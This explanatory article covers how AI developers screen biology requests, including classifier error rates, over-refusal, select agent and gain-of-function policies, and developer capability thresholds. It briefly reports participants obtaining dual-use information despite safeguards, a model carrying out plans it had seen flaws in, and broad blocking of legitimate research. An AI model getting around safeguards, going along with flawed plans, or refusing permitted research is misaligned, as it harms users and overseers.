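# How AI misuse rules separate hazardous biology from legitimate science

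## Dual-use biology and the classifiers that screen for misuse

AI companies block or limit their models' answers to some biology questions, because knowledge that helps a vaccine laboratory can also help someone make a weapon. Deciding what to restrict is hard because a legitimate scientist and a malicious actor may ask the same question. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), in which Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, explains its restrictions, gives two examples. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. If the requester's identity is unknown, a request for help with either task looks much like one from someone who wants the pathogen or toxin to cause harm. Anthropic adds that sophisticated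 attackers exploit this similarity by presenting dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

Dual-use biology is biological knowledge or work that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It includes far more than weapons science, because most techniques for growing, altering or measuring a microbe work the same way whatever the purpose. A developer that blocked all of it could not offer biologists a useful tool, so each developer defines a restricted category of biological content that it blocks, limits or reserves for approved users. A misuse classifier is an automated system, usually a smaller AI model running beside the main one, that checks whether requests or answers fall into a restricted category. Over-refusal is the blocking or declining of a request that the developer meant to allow.

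Restrictions exist because of uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available resources. In most studies, those resources are an ordinary internet connection. Uplift can also be beneficial. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how the company's GPT-5 model made a molecular cloning protocol, a standard way of copying a piece of DNA, 79 times more efficient. A drug company would pay for that ability, but it is hard to see how a model could provide it only to drug companies.

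### Counting a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can flag a permitted request, which is a false positive, or miss a restricted one, which is a false negative. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10,000 biology requests in a day, 100 of which are actually restricted.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted request | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
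| Permitted request | 360 (false positives) | 9,540 | 9,900 |
| Total | 450 | 9,550 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of restricted requests that the classifier catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are actually restricted, here 90 of 450, or 20%. Four out of five flags are mistakes, even though the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 4% of permitted requests. Restricted requests are so rare in this example that even a small error rate on permitted requests produces more wrong flags than correct ones.

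If the developer sets the classifier to flag more requests, so that it misses only one restricted request instead of ten, and false positives rise to 1,881, recall rises to 99% and precision falls to 5%. The classifier then wrongly flags 169 more permitted requests for each of the nine additional restricted requests it catches. Whether that trade-off is justified depends on what those nine requests could have led to, which the table doesn't show.

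In 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its general-release model, with a classifier that blocked almost all biology. It accepted a high number of false positives because it thought that misuse could be catastrophic. Instead of refusing flagged requests, the system fell back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. In August the company retrained the classifier and, in its own testing, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fewer fallbacks could also mean that the classifier misses more harmful requests, but Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content. As a safety margin, the classifier still blocks some content that is very likely benign but close to restricted content.

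None of these counts measures intent. A virologist working on a vaccine who asks a question inside the restricted category is counted among the table's 90 correct flags, not its 360 mistakes. A developer could therefore eliminate over-refusal and still turn away many honest scientists. Fable 5 was in roughly this position after the August update. By Anthropic's own account, it still fell back on questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A more accurate classifier would not change that, because the existing one was working as Anthropic intended.

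### Where a developer can enforce the boundary

A developer can first limit misuse by removing hazardous material from the training data before the model learns from it. Later, the developer can train the model to decline certain requests or answer them only in general terms. Misuse classifiers act as filters around the model, checking both requests and answers. When a filter blocks either one, this is a provider-side refusal, as distinct from a refusal that the model writes. Staff can review accounts for patterns of misuse that no single request would reveal. Access rules can loosen or tighten restrictions for particular users. For example, trusted access programmes give vetted users a model with looser restrictions.

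In practice, developers combine these safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model in September 2026, lists real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, threat intelligence, a bug bounty programme and rapid-response options for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around the safeguards. It also lists security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the classifiers that operate outside it.

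### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about these rules often confuse three questions: how capable a model must be before restrictions apply, which content the developer restricts, and who is exempt. The answer to one can change without changing the others.

Developers commit in advance to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. They have tended to act before they were sure that a model had reached it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts all three models of that family, including the cheapest, in the "High" class for biological and chemical risk. About a year earlier, OpenAI had put GPT-5 in the same class while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

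A developer can restrict more content without finding that a model has crossed a new capability threshold, as the Mythos 5.1 card shows. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, and the company conservatively treats its recent models as having reached it. The higher one covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the higher threshold, but still expanded its restrictions on dual-use research biology.

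Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations with beneficial projects in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Mythos. An approved laboratory may therefore get an answer from Mythos 5.2 to a question that Fable 5.2 will not handle for a member of the public.

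The right response to a complaint about a blocked question depends on the reason for the complaint. A toxicologist might say that the model is too weak to be dangerous, which better capability tests would address. If the complaint is that the question was harmless, it calls for a narrower category or a more precise classifier. A toxicologist might also argue that those of good standing should not face the filter at all, which calls for a way to prove who they are.

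### Why developers restrict biology at all

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for singling out biology as a risk from large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind general-purpose chatbots. First, in the worst case a virus could spread far beyond its first target, unlike weapons with local effects. Second, DNA synthesis has become cheaper and laboratory kits more standard, so materials are less of an obstacle to an attacker and know-how is a larger share of what remains. Anthropic considers the risk low in probability but high in impact, and says that its own staff disagree about its size.

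Models now do well on written tests of biological knowledge, but their judgement is weaker. The Virology Capabilities Test asks about practical problems in virology, some of them shown in images. On Anthropic's scoring, experts averaged 0.22 and Mythos 5.1 reached 0.58. Anthropic also had outside specialists work with a version of the model without safeguards. The biologists among them gave it a median of 2 on an uplift scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist.

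The newest models show the same unevenness. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model in the 16 hours available, but no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes two experts in pandemic science who found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra weak at combining known biology into new threats.

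Testing a model alone gives only indirect evidence of how much it helps a person. To measure this directly, researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. The results so far depend heavily on whether the work is done on a computer or in a laboratory.

AI models can greatly improve novices' accuracy on biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, while the novices had ample time. The models working alone often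 did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Most participants also reported little trouble getting dual-use information despite the safeguards. In Anthropic's own 2025 trials, people planning a hypothetical weapons effort on paper also scored much higher with Claude than with the internet alone.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on hands-on laboratory tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The trial found no significant overall uplift from AI.

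Nine successes in total are weak evidence. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and at the actual rates, the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the evidence from all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The results are consistent with a modest benefit or none. They do count against the idea that the fourfold gain on computer-based tasks carries over to lab work, at least for those models and users. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

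Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that part of this result was due to the models often giving wrong advice. Another reading is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the feel for a procedure that comes only with practice, which text cannot supply. One task included a planning step that people could do entirely at the computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 participants in the AI group as getting this step right, but the new count found that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method. Twelve finished the task, so the success rate at the bench among those with a correct plan was 41% rather than 21%. The 29 may have been abler than the other participants, so 41% is probably too high an estimate for everyone else. But 2026 models no longer make several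 of the mistakes that held people back.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also worked on the reanalysis and helped create the virology test, so the two pieces are not independent. Better advice on a planning step also does not complete an experiment, and only another laboratory trial with current models could show how much of the gap has closed. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case, which is what the developers' restrictions address.

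## Lists of pathogens and experiments that AI rules borrow from

Governments defined dangerous biology long before AI companies had to. One approach is to list organisms and toxins and regulate whatever people do with them. The other is to describe kinds of experiment, or the results an experiment might produce, and review any project that fits. Officials designed both for laboratories, where they can inspect a freezer or withhold a grant, but AI developers who borrow them apply them to text.

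### Lists of organisms

The best-known organism list is the US list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession and transfer the Federal Select Agent Program regulates. US officials began controlling transfers between laboratories in the 1990s. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain groups of people from possessing select agents, and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register their holdings and staff to pass a government security check. A microbiologist who wants to grow a listed bacterium must meet these requirements whether the aim is a diagnostic kit or basic research.

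The regulations are more precise than the list of names suggests. They exclude particular weakened strains, including some vaccine strains, and allow laboratories to hold small amounts of listed toxins without registering. Regulators also revise the list, and have removed several livestock pathogens from it. Anyone who copies only the names into another rulebook leaves out the exclusions, and the copy will eventually be out of date as regulators revise the original.

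The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among about 40 countries and the European Union, keeps similar lists for export licensing. They cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, related genetic material and dual-use equipment such as fermenters. Each member requires export licences for these items under its own law. The group also controls the transfer of technical know-how, but it exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, so much of what a chatbot could tell someone about a listed pathogen would need no licence.

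Biosafety levels (BSLs) grade the containment that work with an organism requires. They range from BSL-1, an ordinary teaching laboratory, to BSL-4, where staff wear air-supplied suits or work through sealed cabinets. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) separately sorts microbes into four risk groups by the danger they pose to people. The two numbers often match, but the biosafety level also depends on the procedure. For example, laboratories can handle some patient samples containing the tuberculosis bacterium at BSL-2, but growing the bacterium in culture requires BSL-3.

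Both gradings measure the risk of accidents. Tuberculosis ranks high because it can infect laboratory staff through the air. It is an unlikely weapon because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, and it is not a select agent. A rule that uses BSL-3 as a stand-in for misuse risk will restrict a lot of work on one of the world's deadliest infectious diseases.

The risk groups may also move. They are in an appendix to the NIH Guidelines, which use a third kind of trigger, a technique. The Guidelines apply to institutions that work with recombinant or synthetic nucleic acids, broadly DNA and RNA that people have joined or made artificially. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general. The draft would also cover toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease, according to NIH's table of changes (2026). The risk groups would go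 into supplementary material, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which took comments until October 19.

Any list of dangerous organisms and toxins also covers harmless work on them, such as sequencing the genome of a listed virus from a patient sample or designing an antidote to a listed toxin. Lists also miss organisms that nobody has thought to add and experiments that make an unlisted microbe more dangerous. The virus that caused the covid-19 pandemic, for example, is not itself a select agent. The great practical advantage of lists is that two people can usually agree on whether a name is on one.

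### What the select agent laws cost

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the 2001 and 2002 laws. They analysed the literature on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, before and after 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to each field, traced which institutions published together, and compared the number of papers with the US research money awarded.

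The field grew by most of these measures. More people published more papers on both agents, and the networks of collaborating institutions expanded. The researchers had expected work to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, but it did not. Co-authorship between US and foreign scientists increased for Ebola but fell for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This is odd because the laws should have burdened that anthrax work least. Scientists may have been avoiding the subject as well as the regulated material, though co-authorship counts can't show why a collaboration ended.

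Select agent research clearly suffered in two ways. Author turnover increased, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The cost per paper, based on papers published per million dollars awarded, also rose roughly two- to fivefold.

That last figure may reflect a surge in funding as well as regulation. Funding for biodefence soared after the anthrax letters, at the same time as the laws took effect. When a government suddenly spends far more on a small field, and some of the money goes to new high-containment buildings and to products rather than papers, it will get fewer papers per dollar even if it adds no rules. *Klebsiella*, the control, had no comparable surge, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the laws from that of the funding. The study also covers only two organisms, and its data cannot show how many projects scientists never started or how many attacks the laws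 prevented.

The paper is still one of the few attempts to measure how much an organism list hinders legitimate science, and the direction of its efficiency result is plausible. The size of the effect does not carry over to AI, because select agent laboratories pay for guards, inventories and clearances, while a biologist loses time and perhaps an idea when a chatbot declines a question.

### Lists of experiments

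In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the geneticist Gerald Fink, who chaired the committee. The committee named seven "experiments of concern" that it thought deserved expert review before anyone carried them out or published them in full. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
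- give a pathogen resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen more transmissible
- change the range of hosts a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- enable the weaponisation of a biological agent or toxin

The committee did not propose to ban these experiments. It wanted scientists to review them, largely through biosafety committees that institutions already had.

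US policy later used the term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for legitimate life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. The first government-wide DURC policy, in 2012, combined the two approaches by requiring review only for projects that involved one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to produce one of seven listed effects, which resembled Fink's. A 2014 policy gave research institutions their own duties, and a 2017 framework dealt separately with pathogens that might cause a pandemic.

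Defining hazardous experiments by their results comes closer to what people fear than listing organisms does, but it too covers work that few would call dangerous. Virologists often change a human virus's host range by adapting it to mice so that they can test a vaccine in them. Drug developers study how microbes become resistant to a new antibiotic so that doctors can use it well. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) notes that the popular label "gain of function" also covers much research that is not high risk.

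The harder problem is that reviewers have to decide before scientists run the experiment, when no one knows the result. A review based on expected results will miss surprises and will sometimes delay projects that never produce the feared result.

### The May 2024 policy

The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to combine the approaches. It merges the 2012, 2014 and 2017 rules into two categories of federally funded research. A project falls into a category only if it meets all three of that category's tests.

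| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Organism | A select agent or toxin, a risk group 4 pathogen, most of risk group 3, or an unclassified human pathogen that calls for BSL-3 or BSL-4 | A pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that the work is likely to give such potential |
| Expected result | Any of nine, including greater transmissibility, virulence or toxicity, a changed host range, or resistance to treatment | Greater transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion in humans, or the making, use or transfer of an extinct or previously enhanced pandemic pathogen |
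| Assessed risk | Someone could misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat | The work would create, use or transfer an enhanced or extinct pandemic pathogen that may pose a significant threat |
| Reviewers | The institution and the funding agency | The same two, plus the federal department above the agency |

A pathogen with pandemic potential is one that could probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause at least moderate disease. It becomes a pathogen with *enhanced* pandemic potential only through experiments, so a naturally occurring virus never counts as enhanced, however dangerous. If a project fits both categories, Category 2 applies.

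Requiring all three tests removes much of the harmless work that either approach alone would include. A laboratory sequencing Ebola virus meets the organism test for Category 1 but expects none of the nine results. Researchers studying how tuberculosis becomes resistant to a drug may well expect one of them, but the drafters excluded the tuberculosis bacterium, HIV and several others from the risk group 3 pathogens they covered. However, a project can raise serious concern and still fall outside both categories. The drafters acknowledged this and encouraged institutions to watch for such work voluntarily.

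The policy also lists work that is typically outside Category 2:

- surveillance, including sampling, sequencing and basic characterisation, if nobody modifies the pathogen to make it more transmissible or virulent in humans
- testing and producing vaccines and related products, including the fast-growing strains that manufacturers need
- developing and evaluating antiviral treatments for viruses already circulating in people

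Researchers whose projects fall under these exclusions must still report an unexpected result that belongs in Category 2. The exclusions don't apply to Category 1, so a vaccine project that would probably make a select agent resistant to an existing treatment still needs a Category 1 risk assessment.

The tests depend heavily on whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", meaning that people with relevant expertise would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident of it, but results that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so two careful committees could read the same proposal differently. The scientist proposing the work, who knows most about it but also has an interest in getting it funded, makes the first assessment. An institutional committee then checks it.

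For purely computational work, including AI models that could help design an enhanced pathogen, the drafters offered only voluntary guidance.

### The 2025 order and its replacement policy

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises US lawmakers, found it unclear whether the older policies still governed research in the meantime. Under the order, NIH suspended funding for projects that met the order's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and refused to consider exceptions. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), counts 40 projects paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, whose bacterium the policy drafted in 2024 had exempted by name.

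The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, ends all federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project meets the definition if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven results and could also have significant negative consequences for society. The seven results closely follow the 2012 list, which led to a review and applied to 15 agents. Under the new policy, a project can lose its funding if it involves almost any microbe or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants, food or materials and meets the definition.

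Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of research. That is true of Category 1, but Category 2 already had no fixed list of organisms. The bigger changes are therefore that the new policy drops the organism test everywhere and bans the worst cases instead of reviewing them.

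An independent review body will examine projects that "could potentially" produce one of the seven results, to check that they do not meet the definition of banned research. The boundary between a banned project and a reviewable one lies between "substantial risk" and "could potentially", but the policy does not define a substantial risk. Because the definition also includes the word "achieves", a project that nobody expected to be dangerous can become ineligible when its results come in. Its scientists must then stop at once and report within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can mean up to five years without federal life-science funding, so cautious scientists have good reason to avoid projects near the boundary.

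The policy replaces the 2024 exclusions with a general assurance that it does not prohibit the development of essential medical products and countermeasures, and a footnote saying that the benefits of countermeasure research should be weighed against the risks. ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, calls the result "a single, clear standard" in its statement *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules for such research, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which fears that the broad categories will impede responses to future outbreaks. Lipsitch's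 point seems stronger for now, since so much depends on how agencies interpret the terms.

As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have published those interpretations. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance, which ran out in mid-November, but another gives departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and review mechanisms are in place. The select agent regulations and export controls continue unchanged.

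The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when it designs new forms of biological agents, unless the research involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. The policy applies once a scientist proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory. AI developers can therefore use its terms to describe dangerous results, but it has no rule for deciding which questions a model should answer.

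### What AI benchmarks reuse

Two published tests of how AI models respond to biology requests borrow openly from these definitions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorts its requests mainly by organism. A request is "borderline" if it involves a protein from a BSL-3 organism or a World Health Organization priority pathogen. It is "dual-use" if the protein comes from a select agent or a BSL-4 organism, or if a protein database labels the protein a toxin. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) labels each task with a biosafety level and with risk flags adapted from the Fink report. Neither test sorts its tasks by the Australia Group lists or the two categories of the 2024 policy. Outside researchers built both tests, so the tests are not evidence of which lists the companies' own classifiers follow.

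The borrowed labels have the same faults as the originals. One "dual-use" request in RefusalBench is for a protein that binds tightly to a listed bacterial toxin, which a scientist might also request when starting work on a detector or an antidote. The "borderline" counterpart replaces the toxin with a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium.

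## Capability thresholds that trigger biology restrictions

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly classify AI models, unlike lists of organisms and experiments, which classify a scientist's work. The companies define each capability threshold by how much a model would help a hypothetical person who wants to make a weapon. For biologists, the most important details are how much that person already knows and whether the weapon is known or new.

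### Novices with known weapons, experts with new ones

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, details the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, which Anthropic calls CB-1 in its system cards, concerns people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, and known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

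The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches it if it can replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as covid-19. Perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets similar thresholds. According to the GPT-5.6 system card, a model counts as High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It counts as Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention.

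Google DeepMind also began with two levels in 2024, one for amateurs making known agents and one for experts making new ones. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has a single "critical capability level" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, describes scenarios for both low-skilled and high-skilled attackers and grades a model by how much it would contribute to them.

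| Level | Assumed attacker | Assumed weapon | What the developer plans to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Known | Run classifiers, exempt trusted users, watch for jailbreaks, secure the weights |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | New | Extend those protections to more uses, advise policymakers on early detection |
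| OpenAI High | Novices | Known | Add safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or a model working without people | New, for the expert | Add safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind CBRN (2025) | Actors with low to medium resources | Either | Approve a written safety case before general release |
| Meta (2025) | Low-skilled to high-skilled actors | Either | Withhold a model that gives significant uplift, halt development of one that uniquely enables an attack |

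In August 2025, xAI, the developer of Grok, published a framework that includes a release criterion based on a model's behaviour rather than its ability. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. This avoids arguments about how capable a model is, but the criterion's strictness depends on which requests xAI counts as restricted.

None of the five companies' frameworks limits how much legitimate research a developer may block. Anthropic's comes closest to protecting researchers, because its safeguards include exemptions for trusted users. When the company described its planned safeguards in 2024, it listed "balancing security and model utility" among the subjects that needed more research. Google DeepMind and Meta mention the benefits of access only in general terms.

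The thresholds also don't specify which topics the safeguards will cover. If Anthropic treats a model as having reached CB-1, a virologist knows that classifiers will be running, but not whether they will block a question about growing a vaccine strain. The company decides that later, when it works out what the imagined attacker would need to ask.

### From threat model to filter in May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is an unusually full public account of that later step. The company's policy at the time required a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) once the company could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold called CBRN-3. A model crossed that threshold, which was close to today's CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Under version 2.2 of the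 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release such a model once it had the ASL-3 safeguards in place and had checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

Anthropic studied how an attacker might behave with help from the consultancy Deloitte, SecureBio and an expert workshop held by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It concluded that a non-expert would need weeks or months to carry out the most worrying plans and would ask the model dozens of questions. The safeguards therefore focused on denying people sustained, reliable guidance. Anthropic provisionally left shorter interactions out of its main analysis because it thought they were less likely to help a novice. It acknowledged that it was unsure about this, but believed the safeguards would reduce those risks too.

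The company's policy required robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model, which the company interpreted as putting significant obstacles in the way of the most likely routes to harm. It measured that harm against what an attacker could have done with the tools of 2023. It rejected a stricter reading that would have required guarding against every route, however improbable, because it judged the burden out of proportion to the benefits. This was probably the most important choice in the report for biologists. The stricter reading would have justified a far wider filter, because so much of microbiology could play some part in an improbable attack.

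Finally, Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise "uses of concern" and to block information that an attacker would need to carry out the threats it had identified. Content is therefore restricted according to its role in an attack. Anthropic reasonably removed details that might help attackers from the public version, but without them honest users cannot predict what the classifiers will block. A researcher cannot tell, for example, whether a particular culture technique counts as something a weapon-maker would need.

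The report mentions legitimate users mostly when discussing how to limit the effect of safeguards on them. Anthropic weighs that effect as one of four factors when it chooses how to respond to a new jailbreak. It also aimed for a lower false positive rate in the classifiers it deployed than in an earlier research version. Some users could have the classifiers removed if their work required it and they passed a manual check.

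### Anthropic rewrites its upper threshold

Until 2026 the novice threshold determined most of what Anthropic blocked. The company has had trouble defining the upper threshold. According to Anthropic's (2026) online change log, it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy, and the upper threshold now covered models that could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to produce weapons far more damaging than covid-19.

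Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that this wording did not work. On a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help because they made people more productive. The company had been judging its models against a tougher standard, closer to having a world-leading expert permanently on call. It said it would probably revise the text, and did so on May 26.

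Under the revision, a model meets the threshold only if it can replace rare expertise, whereas before it had only to help significantly. But the weapon now needs to be only as damaging as covid-19, rather than far worse.

A company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it invites suspicion. Anthropic did disclose the problem before making the change, and a threshold that many existing models had already crossed would not have distinguished between them. But the change probably affected the result for the next major model, Mythos 5. In its system card, Anthropic judges that the model can probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success. It would be hard to argue that this is not significant help, but Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not meet the threshold as reworded.

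The February rewrite also changed Anthropic's commitments by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For a model past CB-2, it recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-staffed attackers could not reliably defeat. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to an "expanded set of potential use cases". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out in its commentary *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's commitment to keep ASL-3 protections at the weapons thresholds holds whatever competitors do.

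### Why expert thresholds reach professional research

The phrase "expanded set of potential use cases" matters a great deal to working biologists. A novice trying to make a known weapon needs instruction in what specialists already know, so a developer can block much of that instruction without hindering most of them. But an expert team trying to make a new weapon needs help designing molecules, choosing between approaches and working out why an experiment failed, and drug companies want the same help.

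The tests for the upper thresholds show how much hazardous biology overlaps with legitimate science, because they measure abilities that would also be useful to a biotechnology company. Anthropic and OpenAI both test whether their models can predict which variants of a virus shell will assemble correctly. The shell belongs to adeno-associated virus (AAV), a harmless virus that gene therapies use to carry DNA into cells. OpenAI's other two tests for the Critical level concern proteins that bind to a target and DNA sequences that attract the proteins controlling genes.

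OpenAI chose its tests based on what it thinks holds attackers back. It thinks novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, while experts struggle to design a new pathogen. It set an indicative threshold for each test, often using the scores or opinions of human experts.

| OpenAI test | Level | Indicative threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
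| Troubleshooting in virology | High | 31% | 55.5% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | High | 54% | 43.5% |
| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | 84.1% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | High | 36.4% | 48.0% |
| AAV shell assembly | Critical | 0.600 | 0.529 |
| Protein binding | Critical | 30% | Below threshold |
| DNA design | Critical | Beats a standard tool 90% of the time | Below threshold |

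The tacit knowledge score counts refusals as correct answers, so that a cautious model does not look less able than it is. Based on these results, OpenAI classed the family as High but not Critical. The company still reserves the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users. Two outside experts found the later GPT-6.2 Astra weak at combining known biology into new threats, a weakness that bears directly on the Critical level.

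Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence that Mythos 5 might have reached CB-2 came from a crop protection exercise. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered plant pathogen. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three pairs without one outscored all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

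Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be true, but there were only six pairs, and all of them had the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the advantage would have been without it. When the company ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five pairs, the specialists did slightly better, though the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'.

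However, Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also tended to accept whatever plan the user proposed, and sometimes carried out plans in which it had spotted flaws. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. The company thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

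Because of these doubts, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with broad biology classifiers that restrict "frontier research capabilities in biology". It kept the expanded restrictions for the 5.1 models, which also fell short of the threshold. As a result, the restrictions came to cover much of professional biology. The ASL-3 classifiers targeted what a beginner would need to make a known weapon, while the 2026 classifiers also cover research help that would be valuable to almost any advanced laboratory.

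### How reliable are the determinations?

Crossing CB-2 thus did not trigger the restrictions on research biology. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this as evidence that the two thresholds are not enough to guide decisions. It proposes keeping them as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks for an attacker.

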